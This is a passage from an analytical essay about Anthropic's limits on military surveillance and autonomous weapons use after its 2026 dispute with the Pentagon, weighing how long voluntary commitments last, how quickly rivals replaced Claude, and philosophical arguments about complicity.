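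This suggests that the military limits won't last either. The pause pledge lasted 29 months, from September 2023. By December 2026, the military limits had lasted about as long, counting from the first government exceptions in June 2024. But age is not much of a guarantee, since Google's 2018 pledge on weapons had lasted more than six years when the company deleted it.

But Anthropic gave up the pause commitment before any situation had required a pause, and it kept the military limits after the Pentagon had threatened to seriously harm its business. Part of the reason is probably that a long pause could have ended Anthropic's position among the leading developers, whereas it could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer.

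The logic behind the military limits also differs from Anthropic's logic about a pause. Anthropic argued against pausing alone on the grounds that a danger doesn't shrink if someone else causes it instead. Likewise, the people in surveillance records are no safer if xAI's model does the analysis. By that reasoning, Anthropic should have been willing to drop the surveillance limit too. Its refusal suggests the limit was partly about what Anthropic itself would take part in, which is an ethical reason more than a calculation about risk.

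### How well developers keep voluntary promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides some systematic evidence on how developers treat promises that no law enforces. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Palantir, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release, protecting their weights from theft and reporting what the models can do. The paper uses a detailed scoring sheet based on these commitments to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

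OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers could score only what they could see, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. But anyone relying on the promise also has to judge it by what they can see. A limit on what a customer does inside a classified network would probably score near zero on this kind of sheet, even if both sides kept it faithfully.

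*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The researchers thought the frameworks fell far short of ordinary industrial practice, even though a document like Anthropic's scaling policy looks more formal than the military limits.

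Abiri expects promises of this kind to last only until they become inconvenient. His example is OpenAI, which had treated advertising as a last resort and then announced personalised adverts in January 2026. Abiri blames institutional design, not bad faith, because nothing outside the company makes it keep the promise when its interests change. Anthropic's refusal in February is a counterexample, because the limits had by then become extremely inconvenient. But it is only one case, and the scores suggest it isn't typical.

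### What a refusal is worth when rivals will supply

The last requirement, an effect on the danger, is the hardest to judge. One can estimate it roughly by multiplying the capability the customer loses by the time it needs to replace it. If the best available substitute does a job 80 per cent as well as Claude, and the Pentagon has to use it for ten months, the Pentagon loses 20 per cent of ten months, or the equivalent of two months of the forbidden use.

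The replacement of Claude gives some evidence on both numbers. On 27 February, the day of the break, sources told Axios that xAI's Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like substitute, though xAI had already agreed to classified use. Gemini and ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems, according to *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another was technically simple. The rest of the change was slow because any new model had to pass security reviews and staff had built their routines around the old one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

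The dates bear her out:

- On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).
- Three days later a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, reported.
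- In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
- On 10 September Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported his remarks.
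- On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. It had planned to finish by the end of August, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, who relayed the report and put the delay at about two months. The dates suggest something closer to one.

So replacing Claude everywhere took about seven months, and replacing it in Maven took perhaps four or five. The Pentagon kept using Claude until something else was ready, so it lost very little for the permitted uses.

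Anthropic's limit could have delayed the excluded uses by at most roughly seven months. That assumes the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, obeyed the limit, and found no other model useful until the move away from Claude was complete. If Grok could have done the job 80 per cent as well from the start, the delay falls to about six weeks. The 80 per cent is made up, but the true figure may well be higher, because cross-referencing bought location records is more laborious than difficult, and a weaker model can do a lot of it.

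The weapons limit had even less to restrict. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as something like a chatbot running on top of other software and not connected to any weapon. The limit applies to a future use, and by the time the Pentagon wants that use, another developer's model may be the best one for it.

Michael says the change improved things, and that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find Grok much faster. He had led the fight with Anthropic, so he was unlikely to report that soldiers missed Claude. An anonymous official at the same conference said that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office platform, where staff can't build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is little evidence of which model is better.

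Changing suppliers, as the Pentagon did during a war, also carries a risk. Kahn, who studies automation bias, expected the bias to increase slightly for a while, because staff who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong would keep checking for those mistakes while its successor made different ones.

The National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model a month after the exclusion, presumably because nothing else was as good at hacking. Refusing to supply Mythos might have set the agency back substantially, at least until a competitor caught up. But neither of Anthropic's limits forbids hacking foreign networks, so the company had much more leverage over a use it permits than over the two it prohibits.

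### Effects on everyone else

The estimate leaves out the refusal's effect on other companies. OpenAI's three red lines include both of the subjects of Anthropic's limits, and so does the sentence in Google's agreement. OpenAI probably wouldn't have promised any limits on surveillance if Anthropic had quietly signed in January. The backlash that forced OpenAI to add stronger wording depended on a public comparison with Anthropic, which OpenAI had just replaced.

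Anthropic's stand also gave employees at other companies something to ask for, though Google's staff could not stop their company from signing its own agreement. In Congress, the dispute helped turn obscure contract wording into proposals for legislation. A statute would do far more than the limit could, so even a small increase in the chance of one passing might outweigh the six weeks or seven months.

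Some indirect effects go the other way. Michael now says that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon was wrong to depend on one model, and that his first aim is to have several. Eight companies have since agreed to supply classified networks. The next developer to refuse something will be much easier to replace, because its competitors will already have passed their security reviews. If the switch took a week and the substitute were 80 per cent as good, the refusal would delay the Pentagon's work by about a day and a half.

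Other developers have also seen the appeals court uphold Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, and any that want a firm limit now have to consider the same outcome. It's hard to say whether imitation or fear will have the larger effect. The agreements of 1 May suggest fear, since none of the companies that signed them has announced a stronger limit than OpenAI's.

All this would change if the leading developers refused the same use together. The Pentagon would have to build its own model, compel a company or rely on open models, and replacement could take years. Google writes in its framework that some protections work for society only if all relevant organisations adopt them.

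### Safety measures, political limits or a respectable cover?

People who call the limits safety measures have the better case on weapons, since Anthropic's objection there was mainly about reliability. That is an engineering judgement, but Anthropic did not publish test results to support it.

The surveillance limit is better described as political, because it concerns what a government may do to its citizens. Anthropic put surveillance in its usage policy rather than among its catastrophic risks. There are still reasons to stretch the word "safety" to cover it, since most people would consider an AI-equipped government that could no longer lose an election a disaster. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which might cover a few such governments.

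Abiri accepts that Anthropic resisted a government harder than any other major AI company has, and he sees this as the problem. He thinks legislatures, treaties and the public should determine whether AI picks bombing targets, rather than one chief executive's moral strength. If he is right, a limit like Anthropic's is a stopgap, and calling it a safety commitment may encourage people to treat the matter as settled.

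The harshest view is that the limits make the permitted work look respectable. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute supplied much of the argument before the dispute began. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which Khlaaf wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that discussion of dangerous AI focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It says this drew attention away from militaries' existing use of commercial models for intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where civilian lives are already at stake. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to keep commercial models out of military systems altogether.

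Their criticism of the frameworks looks correct, since three leading developers have written long plans for severe dangers and none of the plans lists targeting. The criticism also applies to the two limits. A debate about killer robots and mass surveillance of Americans leaves out the analyst using Maven to rank buildings in Iran as targets. Someone who learns that Anthropic has "red lines" may well assume that any use they permit is safe.

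The dispute offers evidence for and against the theory that limits serve as a respectable cover for military work. OpenAI's limits helped make its agreement acceptable, since the contract went ahead after the company strengthened them. The theory fits Anthropic less well. If it had only wanted a cover, it could have accepted vague wording in February, announced a victory and kept the business, but it let the contract go. xAI sold Grok to the Pentagon without any known limits, so a developer can evidently do military work without such a cover.

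A developer can be sincere about limiting some military uses and still mislead people about the uses it permits. Anthropic could reduce this problem with little effort by describing the permitted uses as clearly as the forbidden ones. Amodei came close to doing this in June, when he said that using Claude in connection with the Minab strike would not have crossed the company's lines.

### Does refusing the worst uses excuse the rest?

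Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity, or contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, as a matter of degree. In their account, the degree depends roughly on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, and whether that person shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

A developer can be complicit only in something wrong. If an army uses Claude to help shoot down missiles aimed at a city, Anthropic is not complicit in anything. A pacifist will disagree, but for most people the question of complicity arises only for particular uses, such as a reckless strike.

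If a model ranks the target of a strike, an officer carelessly approves the strike and civilians die, the developer's refusal to let the army use the model for domestic surveillance doesn't change how many people died, how much the ranking contributed or what the developer knew. The refusal only keeps the developer from also being complicit in surveillance. A man who lends his car to a burglar is no less responsible for the burglary because he refused to lend him a gun, although lending both would have been worse.

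Having limits may even increase a developer's responsibility for what it permits. A spreadsheet company can honestly say it never considered whether an army would use its product to choose targets. Anthropic can't say the same of Claude, because it went through the military uses in detail, forbade two and accepted most of the others.

Anthropic can plead ignorance of particular operations, since it doesn't see the prompts. On Lepora and Goodin's approach, ignorance is a partial excuse, but a weaker one if the person could have foreseen the wrong. Anthropic knew that Maven existed to find targets and that armies sometimes hit the wrong targets. It also agreed to the arrangement that keeps it from knowing more.

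Lepora and Goodin think it can sometimes be right to do something that makes you complicit in wrongdoing. One example they discuss is the camps in Zaire to which more than a million people fled after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The men who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps and lived off the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew in November 1994 because it would not go on feeding these men. Other aid workers stayed because the refugees would otherwise have died. Lepora and Goodin think those who stayed could have been complicit and still have done the right thing, if enough lives depended on their staying.

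A developer can defend military work in the same way, by arguing that the good it does outweighs its share in the harm. That may be true of Claude. But the aid workers could see who was eating the food and who was selling it, so each organisation could judge from what it saw. A developer that can't see how an army uses its model has much less evidence to judge from. The argument also depends entirely on the benefits of the permitted work, so the limits add almost nothing to it.

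Another old reply is that somebody else would have done it anyway. Bernard Williams gave it a famous form in a 1973 essay against utilitarianism. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. If only the results count, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning missed George's special responsibility for what he himself does. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), reached a related conclusion from the bombing of Dresden. So many aircraft took part that no single airman made much difference, yet Kutz holds each accountable for joining in.

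Anthropic seems to agree with Williams about surveillance. It refused the work even though a competitor could do it, which makes most sense if it matters who does the work. But then it also matters who ranks the targets. A developer that takes this view can't excuse its part in a bad strike by saying that Grok would have done the same job, because it would be giving up its best reason for refusing anything.
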